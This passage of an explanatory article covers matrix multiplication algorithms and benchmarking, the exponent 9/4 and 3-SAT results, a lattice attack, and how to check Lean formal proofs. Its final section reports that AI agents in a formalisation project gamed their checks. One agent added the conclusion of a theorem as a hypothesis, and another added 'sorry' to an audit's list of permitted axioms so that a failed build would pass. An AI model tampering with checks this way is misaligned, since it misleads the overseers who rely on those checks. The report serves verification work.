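| AMD processor, 32-bit | 12.2% | 12.6% |
| Intel processor, 32-bit | 12.9% | 14.3% |
| ARM processor, 32-bit | 17.9% | 17.9% |

The first column of gains is the fairer one for a user who can't choose the shapes. Even so, the results are good, because they are measured against libraries that chip makers have tuned for years. AlphaTensor's own code did worse in the same tests and was often slower than conventional multiplication on small shapes. The candidates did not include the 48-product algorithm, so the thresholds calculated for it above still need testing.

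For an m×k matrix times a k×n matrix, Zhu and colleagues express speed as 2mnk divided by the running time. This counts the operations of the conventional method whatever the program does, so the reported speed of a fast algorithm can exceed the chip's theoretical peak. The measure is reasonable for comparing programs, but a result above the peak doesn't mean the chip performed operations faster than its peak rate.

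In complete models, the program sped up input processing by 11.5 to 18.1 percent on average. With 8-bit numbers the gain was 11.5 percent, more than the 7.6 percent for the multiplications alone. One likely reason is that the program had computed the sums of weights in advance in the complete models.

Their step-by-step tests show that such gains are hard to predict from counts. With Strassen's method and 16-bit numbers on the H20, the simple version was on average 5.3 percent faster than Nvidia's cuBLAS library, and the fully fused version 7.8 percent faster. An intermediate version ran at inconsistent speeds. It gave each of the chip's 78 processing units a group of seven tiles, one from each product, and for n = 4,096 about 22 percent of the time was wasted because some units sat idle while others finished. Splitting the groups fixed the imbalance, but the units then read data from places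 far apart in memory. The extra traffic pushed the chip to its power limit, and its clock dropped from 1.80 to 1.61 GHz. Reordering the work then made the speed consistent.

### Extra workspace

Fast algorithms also need memory for their intermediate sums and products. Storing all seven products of Strassen's method at once takes 7/4 · n² words for one level of recursion and (7/4)^N · n² for N levels. Three levels need about 5.4n² words, compared with n² for the result itself. The 48 products of the 4×4 algorithm take 3n² words at one level and 9n² at two.

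Dayton and Baker (2026), in *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication*, reduce the workspace by giving up some of the saving in multiplications. They apply Strassen's formulas again to only four of the seven products and multiply the other three conventionally. If k levels of recursion need a fraction f of the conventional multiplications, k + 1 levels need (3 + 4f)/8. Starting from f = 1 with no recursion, this gives 87.5, 81.25 and 78.1 percent for one, two and three levels, and it approaches 75 percent as more are added. The method therefore improves the constant but leaves the power of n at 3.

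In return, the memory, including the space for the result, stays at 2.25n² words for any number of levels. On a single processor thread, the three-level version took 80 percent of the time of a conventional BLAS routine, close to the 78.1 percent expected from the count. Three full levels of Strassen's method would need only 67 percent of the multiplications, but Dayton and Baker found that their version increasingly outperformed the full one as the matrices grew, because it used less memory.

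A program can also save space by computing one product at a time and adding it to the output before starting the next. For the 48-product algorithm, this takes three spare blocks per level, or about 0.2n² words over all levels. However, the program then has to form each sum from scratch, and much of the reduction from 1,216 operations to 315 in the first rational version came from storing and reusing shared sums.

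The alternative basis for the 48 products is the extreme case of storage growth. Each level of conversion turns 16 blocks into 47, so the stored matrix grows by a factor of 2.94. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of double-precision numbers occupies 134 megabytes. After all six levels of conversion, it would occupy 86 gigabytes, and both A and B need converting. Karstadt and Schwartz's basis for 2×2 blocks replaces four blocks with four, so the matrix doesn't grow.

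### The baseline library

A 10 percent gain over a conventional program means little if that program is 20 percent slower than it could be. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) found that, for large multiplications, the conventional kernels generated by a standard compiler ran at 61 to 88 percent of the speed of cuBLAS.

One level of Strassen's method removes 12.5 percent of the multiplications, so it can raise the speed by at most a factor of 8/7. Adding it to a kernel that runs at 80 percent of cuBLAS's speed brings that kernel to at most 91 percent of cuBLAS's speed. Someone could truthfully report a gain of up to 14 percent over the original kernel, even though cuBLAS users would lose speed by switching to the improved one.

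The comparison can also be unfair to the fast algorithm. If its block products run on a poor kernel while the baseline is a tuned library, the test mostly measures the difference between the kernels. Running the fast program with zero levels of recursion separates the effect of the implementation from that of the algorithm, because any difference between that run and the tuned library comes from the implementation.

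### How to benchmark a fast algorithm

1. Choose the matrices from the intended application. Include its real shapes and number format, and some sizes that aren't multiples of 4, because padding or leftover rows cost time too.

2. Compare with the fastest conventional library for that machine, and record its version, the number of threads and the settings. Both programs must use the same precision for inputs, intermediate results and output.

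3. Estimate the break-even size first. Measure F on large conventional multiplications and β on a simple copy, then put them into the inequality. If the measured gain is far above the estimate, check the timing code before believing it.

4. Run zero, one and two levels of recursion. Zero levels should match the library. If one level helps and two don't, the blocks have probably become too small or the traffic too large.

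5. Time everything that a user would have to wait for, including conversions, padding, memory allocation and the final additions. If the program prepares fixed weights in advance, report that time and the extra memory separately.

6. Do a few untimed runs, then alternate between the two programs so that heat and other work on the machine affect both. Report the median and the spread of at least several dozen runs, and watch the clock frequency, since the fast program may draw more power.

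7. Record the peak memory use. If the fast program needs so much that it has to work in smaller batches, time the whole job with those batches.

8. Measure the error on the same runs. If a fast algorithm needs higher precision to be accurate enough, the time that counts is its time at that precision.

9. Publish the results for all shapes, including those where the fast algorithm lost, and give the average both with and without them. If a program chooses between methods, include the time it takes to choose.

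## Reading results that hold only for very large inputs or particular parameters

A benchmark can test the 48-product algorithm because inputs at its break-even sizes fit on real machines. Other machine-found results concern inputs too large for any computer to store. Readers have to study the theorem closely and do some arithmetic to find out whether such a result is useful.

### What an exponent leaves open

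In October 2026 OpenAI proved that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is at most 9/4 over the complex numbers. This means that for every γ > 0, there is a constant C and a method that multiplies n×n matrices in at most C · n^(9/4+γ) operations.

An operation here is one exact addition, subtraction or multiplication, however many digits the numbers have. The constant C can be any size and may grow without limit as γ shrinks. The statement also holds whether or not anybody knows the method.

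The constant C determines how large n must be before the smaller exponent gives a lower operation count. If we ignore γ, C · n^(9/4) is less than the conventional 2n³ when n^(3/4) > C/2. If C were a million, the new method would need fewer operations only above about n = 40 million, and a single double-precision matrix of that size takes 13 petabytes. Every further factor of 1,000 in C raises this threshold by a factor of 10,000.

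### How a cheap task gives a bound on ω

The proof looks for a task that is cheap to compute but contains a lot of matrix multiplication. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, give a shorter version of OpenAI's argument and a small example of the principle. The task is to compute these four results:

x₁y₀, x₂y₀, x₃y₀ and x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃.

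Computing this directly takes six products. Four are enough for an approximation: x₁(y₀ + εy₁), x₂(y₀ + εy₂), x₃(y₀ + εy₃) and (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)y₀. The first three are close to x₁y₀, x₂y₀ and x₃y₀ when ε is small. Their sum minus the fourth is ε(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃), so dividing by ε gives the last result exactly. The border rank is therefore at most 4, which is enough for a bound on ω.

The task contains two small matrix products, a column of three numbers times a single number and a row of three times a column of three. Doğan and colleagues define the value of a task as, roughly, the amount of square matrix multiplication one can extract from many copies of it. The value can't exceed the cost. An ℓ×m matrix times an m×n matrix has the value (ℓmn)^(ω/3), so each of the two parts has the value 3^(ω/3). Because both parts use the same x's, their values don't simply add up. Doğan and colleagues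 prove that one can add the values after raising them to the power 3/ω, which gives 3 + 3 = 6 here. The whole task therefore has a value of at least 6^(ω/3), and since it costs 4,

6^(ω/3) ≤ 4, so ω ≤ 3 · log 4 / log 6 ≈ 2.321.

That is already lower than 2.371, the record before September 2026, which researchers had reached by refining another method for decades.

To get to 9/4, OpenAI used the multiplication of polynomials. Multiplying a polynomial with a coefficients by one with b coefficients takes ab products directly, but a + b − 1 are enough. For two coefficients each, the products f₀g₀, f₁g₁ and (f₀ + f₁)(g₀ + g₁) do the work of four. Let P(a, b) be the value of this task raised to the power 3/ω. OpenAI found two exchanges, both valid in the approximate sense:

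- Two products of a polynomial f with polynomials of length b can be traded for one of length b − 1 and one of length b + 1. So as b grows, each extra coefficient adds no more to P(a, b) than the one before.
- If f has length a, its product with one polynomial of length 4a − 1 can be traded for three products of length a, one of them with an input and the output exchanged. So P(a, 4a − 1) is at least 3P(a, a).

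P therefore at least triples as b goes from a to 4a − 1, which takes 3a − 1 steps. The amount added per step never increases, so the first step adds at least the average, which is about 2P(a, a)/(3a). Lengthening both polynomials by one coefficient takes two such steps and adds at least about 4P(a, a)/(3a), so P(a, a) grows at least as fast as a^(4/3). But the number of multiplications limits P(a, a) to (2a − 1)^(3/ω). For large a, both can be true only if 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, which means ω ≤ 9/4.

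### A proof without an algorithm, and an algorithm

OpenAI's own proof uses Strassen's theory of the asymptotic spectrum, developed in the 1980s. The proof shows that every consistent way of assigning values to tasks obeys inequalities like those above. A duality theorem then guarantees that suitable algorithms exist, but doesn't produce their tables L, R and P.

In principle, someone could find an algorithm by testing whether the Brent equations have a solution for one block size and number of products after another. The theorem guarantees that this search ends but doesn't bound how long it takes. *What the Machine Invented* (Ying Xie, 2026) surveys 38 of the 372 groups of manuscripts that OpenAI released that month and identifies "existence instead of construction" as a recurring pattern.

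Within weeks, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) replaced the existence argument with an explicit recursive algorithm for integer matrices. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gave another.

Pass starts with a way to get several products out of fewer multiplications. In the smallest case, the aim is to multiply a number α by four numbers p₁, p₂, p₃ and q. Pack them into two polynomials in z, multiply each by α, and add the results with a shift:

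```
E₁ = p₁ − p₂z + εqz
E₂ = p₂ − p₃z
αE₁ + z·αE₂ = αp₁ + εαq·z − αp₃·z²
```

The two terms in αp₂ cancel, which leaves room for αq between αp₁ and αp₃. αE₁ gives the remaining result, αp₂. This doesn't reduce the number of products yet, because each packed polynomial has two coefficients and the total is still four. With longer polynomials, c multiplications give c + 2 results, and each packed polynomial is only one coefficient longer than the originals.

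Applying this in many variables and in all three matrix dimensions gives a fixed scheme for multiplying blocks, which then works recursively like Strassen's. For a given c, the exponent can come as close as one likes to

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

| c | Limit of the exponent |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 2.251 |

The smallest c that beats the old record of 2.371 is 10. One step of the construction replaces w products, each with w columns, by 2w − 1 products with c^(2d) columns each, where d is half the number of variables and w depends on c and d. For c = 10, w works out to about 243 million at d = 4, the smallest d for which this step reduces the total number of columns. A square matrix with that many columns would take about 470 petabytes to store, and this leaves out the overhead of the longer polynomials and of removing ε. Pass calls the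 algorithm "galactic" and its constants enormous.

The explicit algorithm removes one limitation of the original theorem but not the size problem. It also works with integers instead of exact complex numbers, which is closer to what a program does, but an operation on two integers still counts as one step even if they have a million digits.

### Every field, and other shapes of matrix

The restriction to complex numbers came from the proof and turned out to be unnecessary. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) proves ω ≤ 9/4 over every field, including arithmetic modulo 2, and Doğan and colleagues prove the same result by their own method. Such a restriction on an exponent may only mean that nobody has yet written the more general proof, whereas a single algorithm, like AlphaTensor's with 47 products, can fail outside its original number system, as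 the failed attempts at lifting show.

Amanov and colleagues also prove that no use of the same exchanges, combining the listed ingredients under the listed rules, can give a bound below 9/4. This limits only one method of proof, so as of October a different method might still have done better.

The shape of the matrices matters as well. For an n×nᵏ matrix times an nᵏ×n matrix, the same methods give an exponent of 2 when k is at most 1/2, and 1 + k + 1/(4k) when k is larger. The formula gives 9/4 for square matrices but 2.083 for k = 3/4, so 9/4 is the wrong exponent for a product of long, thin matrices. For k = 1/2, an n×√n matrix times a √n×n matrix, the operation count is close to the n² entries of the answer, up to the usual margin and constant.

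### What ω = 9/4 rules out

In November 2026 OpenAI proved that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4 over every field. The theorem concerns arithmetic circuits, which are fixed lists of operations that must produce every entry of AB as an exact formula in the entries of A and B. Maier reports that the paper also shows that, for matrices of every size n ≥ 2, a circuit needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. The Lean file covers the exponent but not this bound.

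The theorem disproves the old conjecture that ω = 2. It also means that a bilinear algorithm for q×q matrices needs at least q^(9/4) products, because its exponent under recursion would otherwise be below 9/4. This is a weak restriction for small matrices:

| Size | Products needed according to ω = 9/4 | Products in known algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 5 | 7, which is optimal |
| 4×4 | 23 | 48 over the rational numbers, 47 modulo 2 |
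| 1,024×1,024 | 5.9 million | 254.8 million with 48 products at each level |

So the theorem doesn't help decide whether 47 products are possible over the complex numbers. It also doesn't cover methods that aren't arithmetic circuits, such as programs that look up the products of small blocks of zeros and ones in a table, or methods for matrices that are mostly zero.

Neither theorem gives a running time or accounts for memory traffic. The upper bound applies to real programs only at sizes where the constant no longer dominates, and Pass's constants make those sizes too large to use in practice. At n = 1,024, the lower bound is about 43 times smaller than the count for the 48-product algorithm, so it does not rule out large improvements at that size.

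### A circuit bound inside the same paper

The November proof contains a result with a wider scope than its title suggests. The proof works by contradiction. An algorithm with an exponent below 9/4 would make it possible to repeatedly compress certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. OpenAI therefore first had to prove that such networks can't become too small.

According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), Or Zamir and Ryan Williams pointed out in *New Scientist* that this also bounds ordinary Boolean circuits, which are built from two-input gates such as AND and OR. The bound means the number of gates must grow faster than the length of the input, which they describe as a long-standing barrier in the field. OpenAI's Lean files cover only the special networks, and Go Check Yourself wrote the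 missing step from circuits to networks in Lean. In *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, Zhou (2026) credits the circuit bound to Weis, derives it again and extends it to other problems.

The bound concerns lists of 2^w words with 2w bits each. If N is the total number of bits, then for large enough w a circuit needs more than

(N · w^η − 3N)/4

gates, where η is some positive number. The proof shows that η exists but doesn't give its value. If η were 0.1, the formula would be negative until w reached 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and a list of 2^59,049 words could not exist anywhere. For theorists this hardly matters, since they had wanted any growth faster than linear. For a designer of real circuits, the bound has no consequences at present.

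### At what size the new 3-SAT algorithms help

A 3-SAT problem is a list of three-term conditions, such as "x or y or not z", on n variables that can each be true or false. Solving it means deciding whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0.

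OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a deterministic algorithm that also counts the solutions, with a proof formalised in Lean. In 2^o(n), the exponent divided by n tends to zero as n grows.

Lance Fortnow gives the main factor in OpenAI's bound as 2^O(n · log log n / √log n) in his blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The fraction log log n / √log n tends to zero very slowly. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms had base 2, the exponent would still be 0.75n for n = 2⁶⁴ and 0.31n for n = 2^1,024.

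The real constants are much larger. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated when Anthropic's proved bound drops below the running time of the best earlier algorithms, then improved the algorithm and calculated again:

| Problem | Original algorithm | After improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Counting solutions, with as many conditions as variables | 2^33,858 conditions | 2^420 conditions |
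| General 3-SAT | 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables | 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables |

The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. The figures for general 3-SAT are estimates, but Tulsyan independently calculated the same 2^33,858 for the original algorithm in the first row.

These figures compare proved bounds, and an algorithm can be faster than its bound. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider avoids this problem by working out what OpenAI's algorithm does with its chosen parameters. The version in the main text tries every choice if there are fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables. Another version, in an appendix, does the same for fewer than 2^131,071 variables and conditions, so both use exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

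Better constants alone wouldn't change this. Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a network of K tables, in which every pair of tables shares some bits. Each level of its recursion squares K and multiplies the exponent per shared bit by about 1/√2. Halving the exponent takes two levels, which multiply log K by 4. For general 3-SAT, the exponent per bit has to fall to the order of 1/10,000 before the algorithm helps. That takes about 13 halvings, which multiply log K by 4¹³, or about 67 million, so K has tens of millions of digits. Majdoddin proves that no algorithm with the same grid structure can help with general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, again judging by the main term of the running time.

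Practical SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which derives a new condition from every dead end to avoid repeating it. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning.

The theorem's bound for 3-SAT, the prototypical hard problem, also does not automatically extend to other hard problems. One can translate a route-planning or subset-sum problem into 3-SAT, but the translation needs many more variables. If n items became n² variables, for example, the new bound would be 2^o(n²), which can be far more than 2ⁿ. Fortnow notes that the best algorithms for Subset Sum and Traveling Salesman still take roughly 2^(n/2) and 2ⁿ steps.

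The immediate effect is on other theorems. Researchers had proved many statements of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem has no fast algorithm", and those no longer show that the problems are hard, though they may still be.

### Which lattice schemes an attack reaches

In cryptography, a change in the exponent of an attack's running time can matter at the sizes people use, even if the attack remains exponential. A lattice is the set of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of a few fixed vectors. Several encryption and signature schemes rely on lattice problems that seem to be hard even for quantum computers, and different schemes rely on different problems.

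In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. HAWK depends on the module lattice isomorphism problem, which asks for the hidden relation between two descriptions of the same lattice. Leaving out the extra structure that keeps the keys short, the secret is a matrix B of whole numbers and the public key is BᵀB, where Bᵀ is B with rows and columns exchanged. A tiny example is

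```
B = | 1  2 |     BᵀB = | 2   5 |
    | 1  3 |           | 5  13 |
```

Recovering a suitable B from BᵀB is easy at this size, but the best known methods take exponential time as the matrices grow.

*some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the attack still takes exponential time but roughly halves the bits of security. If breaking a key took 2¹²⁸ steps before, it would take about 2⁶⁴ afterwards, which is 18 billion billion times fewer. Readers would miss this difference if they were told only that the attack takes "exponential time", because that was also true before. Roughly doubling the size of the matrices would restore the old level of security but make keys and signatures longer.

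The attack doesn't work on Falcon, a related signature scheme that is being standardized, because Falcon depends on a different hard problem. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards for key exchange and signatures, don't use lattice isomorphism either. Their public keys contain a matrix A and a vector As + e, where s and e are secret vectors with small entries, and an attacker has to find s without knowing e. A faster way to recover B from BᵀB doesn't solve that problem, so this attack breaks neither standard at any key size.

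## Comparing a formal proof with the theorem announced

OpenAI published its proof that ω = 9/4 together with files for the proof assistant Lean. Lean's kernel is the small program that checks proofs. If it accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions in the file and a few axioms, whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof. A person still has to compare the theorem in the file with the one in the announcement.

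### A theorem in two lines

One formula from Strassen's method is enough to show how this comparison can go wrong. In Lean, the formula for c₁₂ could look like this:

```
theorem c12 (a₁₁ a₁₂ b₁₂ b₂₂ : ℤ) :
    a₁₁ * (b₁₂ - b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂) * b₂₂ = a₁₁ * b₁₂ + a₁₂ * b₂₂ := by ring
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement, in which ℤ makes the four variables integers. The proof is `by ring`, an instruction to do the algebra automatically.

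Replacing ℤ changes the theorem. Over the natural numbers ℕ, the formula is false because Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0 there. If a₁₁ and b₂₂ are 1 and the other two variables are 0, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. In arithmetic modulo 2, even the damaged formula with a plus in place of the minus is true, and Lean would certify it.

The version over ℤ is correct but narrower than Strassen's method needs. Integers commute, so the theorem doesn't establish that the formula works for matrix blocks. A theorem that covers blocks must allow variables from any ring, including rings in which ab and ba differ.

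### How to read a formal statement

The comparison starts with the definitions. Something named "exponent" may not be the usual exponent, so a reader has to follow each definition down to the standard ones in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and check how special values are handled. Mathlib sets x/0 to 0, and the infimum (greatest lower bound) of an empty set of real numbers to 0. Suppose someone defines ω as the infimum of the growth rates that algorithms achieve, but a slip in the definition of "algorithm" leaves no algorithms. Then ω is 0, and ω ≤ 9/4 has a trivial proof. The same slip couldn't yield a proof of an exact value such as ω = 9/4, because that equation would be false.

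The next step is to list every hypothesis and write out the quantifiers in order. OpenAI's upper bound has the form "for every γ > 0 there is a constant C". If the order were reversed, one C would have to work for every γ, and letting γ tend to zero would give a bound of C · n^(9/4) operations, which is stronger than the result OpenAI announced.

Then try small and extreme cases, such as an empty list, a 1×1 matrix or a polynomial of degree zero.

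A theorem can also be worthless because its hypotheses contradict each other. From k > 5 and k < 3 one can prove anything, including 0 = 1. A single example that satisfies all the hypotheses rules this out. Go Check Yourself does a similar check for its Lean version of the circuit bound, which would be trivially true if the formal model contained no circuit that tests whether the words in a list are all different. The paper constructs such a circuit in Lean for every w ≥ 1, with at most 4N² gates for N input bits. At w = 0 the model contains no circuits at all, but this is harmless because the bound concerns large w.

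The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a software company's article on an OpenAI release, Mathlib depends on three, called `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. An unfinished proof contains the placeholder `sorry`, which appears in the list as `sorryAx`. The article also warns about `native_decide`, a command that leaves part of the checking to the compiler, so a reader has to trust more code. The list doesn't include hypotheses, so a theorem that begins "if P ≠ NP" can have the same three axioms as one without that condition.

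The last step is to rebuild the files from source and check them with a second kernel that other people wrote, since the two kernels are unlikely to have the same bug.

### Separating the statement from the proof

A formal proof of a research result can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, but a human reader only needs to study the statement and the definitions behind it. Lean's *Comparator* tool separates these from the proof. The reader writes or approves a short file, `Challenge.lean`, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. Whoever claims a proof supplies `Solution.lean`, which contains the same theorem with its proof.

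Comparator builds both files in a sandbox that limits what they can write to disk. It compares every definition used in the theorem's statement, so a solution can't pass by changing what "exponent" means. It also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, then runs the solution through Lean's kernel and, optionally, a second kernel called nanoda.

All of this depends on a trustworthy challenge file. A hostile solution could alter the challenge if someone compiles it before running Comparator, so the untrusted solution file must stay untouched until then.

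Some challenges ask the solver for a definition as well as a proof, and a person needs to judge the answer. In an example from Lean's documentation, the solver must supply a statement and prove it equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but Comparator will also accept the Riemann hypothesis itself, because any statement is equivalent to itself.

For OpenAI's ten results of August 2026, the formal proofs save a lot of reading. The manuscript has 249 pages, but noze counts only twelve formal statements to compare with it. In the repository, `sorry` appears only in the challenge files, where it is expected.

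Lean coverage is less uniform in the October release. In a first pass over 38 groups of results, Xie labelled 19 as having their headline theorem formalized in Lean and five others as having only a companion result formalized. For the Mahler conjectures, which concern the volumes of convex bodies, the survey lists a Lean proof for symmetric bodies but not for the general case.

### Division and the proof that ω = 9/4

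The challenge file for ω = 9/4 is short. Maier describes a program as a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, each of which counts as one unit.

The manuscript allows circuits to use division, but the formal proof does not. The formal lower bound therefore covers fewer algorithms than the announced one, and an algorithm that uses division might conceivably be faster. However, Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't lower the exponent, and the argument is short for matrix multiplication.

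Take a program that divides, and run it on P + tA and Q + tB instead of A and B, where P and Q are matrices of constants and t is a symbol. The product is

PQ + t(PB + AQ) + t²AB,

so the coefficient of t² is the answer. Every intermediate result becomes a series f₀ + f₁t + f₂t² + …, and the terms after t² can be dropped. The first coefficients, such as f₀, are constants that one can work out in advance. When the program divides f by g, the quotient h satisfies f = gh, and comparing coefficients gives

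```
h₁ = (f₁ − h₀g₁) / g₀
h₂ = (f₂ − h₀g₂ − h₁g₁) / g₀
```

The only remaining divisions are by the constant g₀, which can be written as multiplications by the constant 1/g₀. The two lines take eight operations. Each multiplication also becomes eight operations, and each addition or subtraction becomes two. A program with T operations therefore becomes a division-free program with at most 8T operations, and the factor of 8 does not change the exponent.

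For example, 1/(1/x − 1/(x + 1)) − x equals x², so this formula squares a number without using multiplication. Replacing x by 1 + tx gives:

```
1/(1 + tx)       =  1   −  xt     +  x²t²    − …
1/(2 + tx)       =  1/2 −  xt/4   +  x²t²/8  − …
difference       =  1/2 −  3xt/4  +  7x²t²/8 − …
its reciprocal   =  2   +  3xt    +  x²t²
minus (1 + tx)   =  1   +  2xt    +  x²t²
```

The coefficient of t² in the last line is x², as it should be.

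The constants in P and Q must be chosen so that no g₀ is zero. This is always possible over an infinite field, but it may not be over a finite one. For instance, x² + x isn't the zero polynomial, but it is zero for both values of x modulo 2. However, the program's outputs are exact formulas, so the program is also correct over a larger, infinite field, and the Lean theorem applies there too. The exponent is therefore 9/4 with or without division.

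The manuscript's bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions is not in the Lean files, but it follows from the formal theorem in a few more steps. Suppose a program uses m multiplications and divisions, not counting those by constants. In the conversion above, each of them leaves one product of two non-constant factors, f₁g₁ or h₁g₁, and the entries of AB are combinations of these m products. Each factor may mix entries of A with entries of B. Multiplying out and keeping only the terms with one entry from each matrix turns every product into two bilinear ones, so 2m products are enough for a bilinear algorithm. Applied recursively, this algorithm has exponent log_n(2m), which can't be below 9/4, so m ≥ n^(9/4)/2. These steps are standard, but they are argued only on paper.

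Maier had read the challenge file but had not built the library. Go Check Yourself reports rebuilding the proof on 5 December 2026 without running any of OpenAI's build scripts. The proof has 257,771 lines in 592 files. Lean's own checker and nanoda both accepted it, and it uses only the three standard axioms. The rebuild also showed that the Lean files prove the bound on networks that test lists for repeated words, for which the manuscript relies on two companion preprints. OpenAI's catalogue still lists the formalisation's review status as "unchecked".

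### Erdős problem 124

A formal statement can match one version of a problem and miss a harder one. In late 2025 Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, proved a statement in Lean that many people took to be the solution of problem 124 in an online collection of Paul Erdős's questions. It concerns whole numbers d₁ < d₂ < … < dᵣ, all at least 3, with

1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

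The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, with each power of each base used at most once. The question's difficulty depends on whether 1, which is d⁰, counts as a power.

In Aristotle's version, 1 counts as a power of each base, and the proof is then only a few lines long. List all the powers in increasing order, with a separate 1 for each base, and let x be any power in the list. For a base d, the powers below x are 1, d, d² and so on up to d^(e−1), where d^e is at least x. Their sum is (d^e − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). By the condition on the bases, these sums add up to at least x − 1, so x is at most 1 more than the sum of the powers before it. If the earlier powers produce every number up to their total S, then including x produces every number up to S + x. Every positive whole number is therefore such a sum, not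 just the large ones.

Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li had conjectured the harder version in 1996, in which the powers start at d¹ or higher and the bases must have no common factor greater than 1. The short proof fails without the 1s. For example, with bases 3, 4 and 7, the available powers up to 15 are 3, 4, 7 and 9, and no selection of them adds up to 15. The condition on common factors is necessary because the bases 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 satisfy the inequality, but without the 1s every sum is a multiple of 3.

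Erdős later repeated the question without the condition on common factors. In that form the answer can be yes only if 1 counts as a power, so Aristotle's version is a fair reading of what Erdős wrote. But it doesn't settle the 1996 conjecture, which someone who heard that AI had solved problem 124 might well have had in mind. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that a dispute over OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force was also partly about whether the formal statement captured the informal one.

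### What reviewers found in the MIP* = RE formalisation

A longer formalisation has more intermediate statements, and any of them can differ from the mathematics it is meant to express. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete record of such problems in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE*. In 63 days, AI agents under their supervision wrote 126,367 lines of Lean and proved a theorem behind MIP* = RE, a result about how much a referee can verify by questioning two provers who share quantum entanglement. The theorem concerns a test in which the referee asks the provers for values of a polynomial at points and along lines. If the provers pass with high probability, their answers must agree with polynomials of low degree, up to an error ν.

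Whenever the formal and published proofs seemed to disagree, the project opened a "gap note". There were 25 of these, in eight categories:

| Outcome | Notes |
|---|---|
| Conditions of the main theorem corrected | 2 |
| Formal statements or proofs that didn't match the paper, repaired in Lean | 3 |
| Wording or scope clarified | 5 |
| Error bounds corrected | 5 |
| Special cases given their own proof | 3 |
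| Constant adjusted | 1 |
| Definition redesigned | 1 |
| Formal design checked and found correct | 5 |

The formal theorem corrects two conditions in the published one. The published theorem requires k ≥ md, where k is a number of samples and the polynomials have m variables and degree d. Its error ν is proportional to k². If d = 0, k can be 0, which makes ν = 0. The provers' answers would then have to match a constant exactly, which is impossible if they answer 0 at one point and 1 at another. The formal theorem therefore requires k > 0. It also raises the minimum k from md to 400md.

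Lean was good at exposing mistakes in the published proof, because a false step can't be proved. The paper justified the inequality (1 + 1/(100m))(m² + 3) ≤ (m + 1)² with "because m ≥ 2", but the induction starts at m = 1, where the left side is 4.04 and the right side is 4. A sharper estimate repaired the step.

In an early version of the main theorem, an agent changed the statement by adding a hypothesis, a "bridge package" that contained the theorem's conclusion. The proof was one line that returned this hypothesis. Lean accepted it because any statement implies itself, and neither searching for `sorry` nor listing the axioms would have revealed the problem.

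Another lemma was supposed to produce projectors (matrices that equal their own square) close to a given measurement. The draft statement left out the closeness requirement, so an agent proved it with a 1×1 matrix on an unrelated space. An automated reviewer flagged the problem the same day, but the change went into the library anyway. In a third case, the paper equates two expressions for an operator, but the draft defined the first as the second, which made the equation true by definition. A reviewer noticed this after 29 days.

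The number of remaining `sorry` placeholders was a poor measure of progress. On 29 April only one was left, but 114 of the 283 target statements were still unsettled. Restoring the intended statements raised the count of placeholders to ten before it reached zero on 23 May.

Lu and colleagues also classified all 21,651 comments and reports from reviewers, most of them AI agents. They put 55 percent under mathematics and agreement with the paper, 32 percent under exposition and library design, and 12 percent under checking and infrastructure. These shares are rough, because a language model annotated the comments and a keyword program sorted them. On one subset, the keyword program put 57 percent in the first category, while a separate classification put 37 percent there. Reviewers claimed a defect or a plausible risk in only 3,953 comments, and several comments can concern the same problem.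 For 713 of these comments, a repair was visible in the same discussion.

Agents could also tamper with the checks. On 20 May, an agent repairing a failed build added `sorry` to the list of axioms that the project's own audit expected, so that the audit would pass. A review found the change fourteen minutes later, before it reached the main library. With Comparator, the person doing the checking controls the list of permitted axioms.

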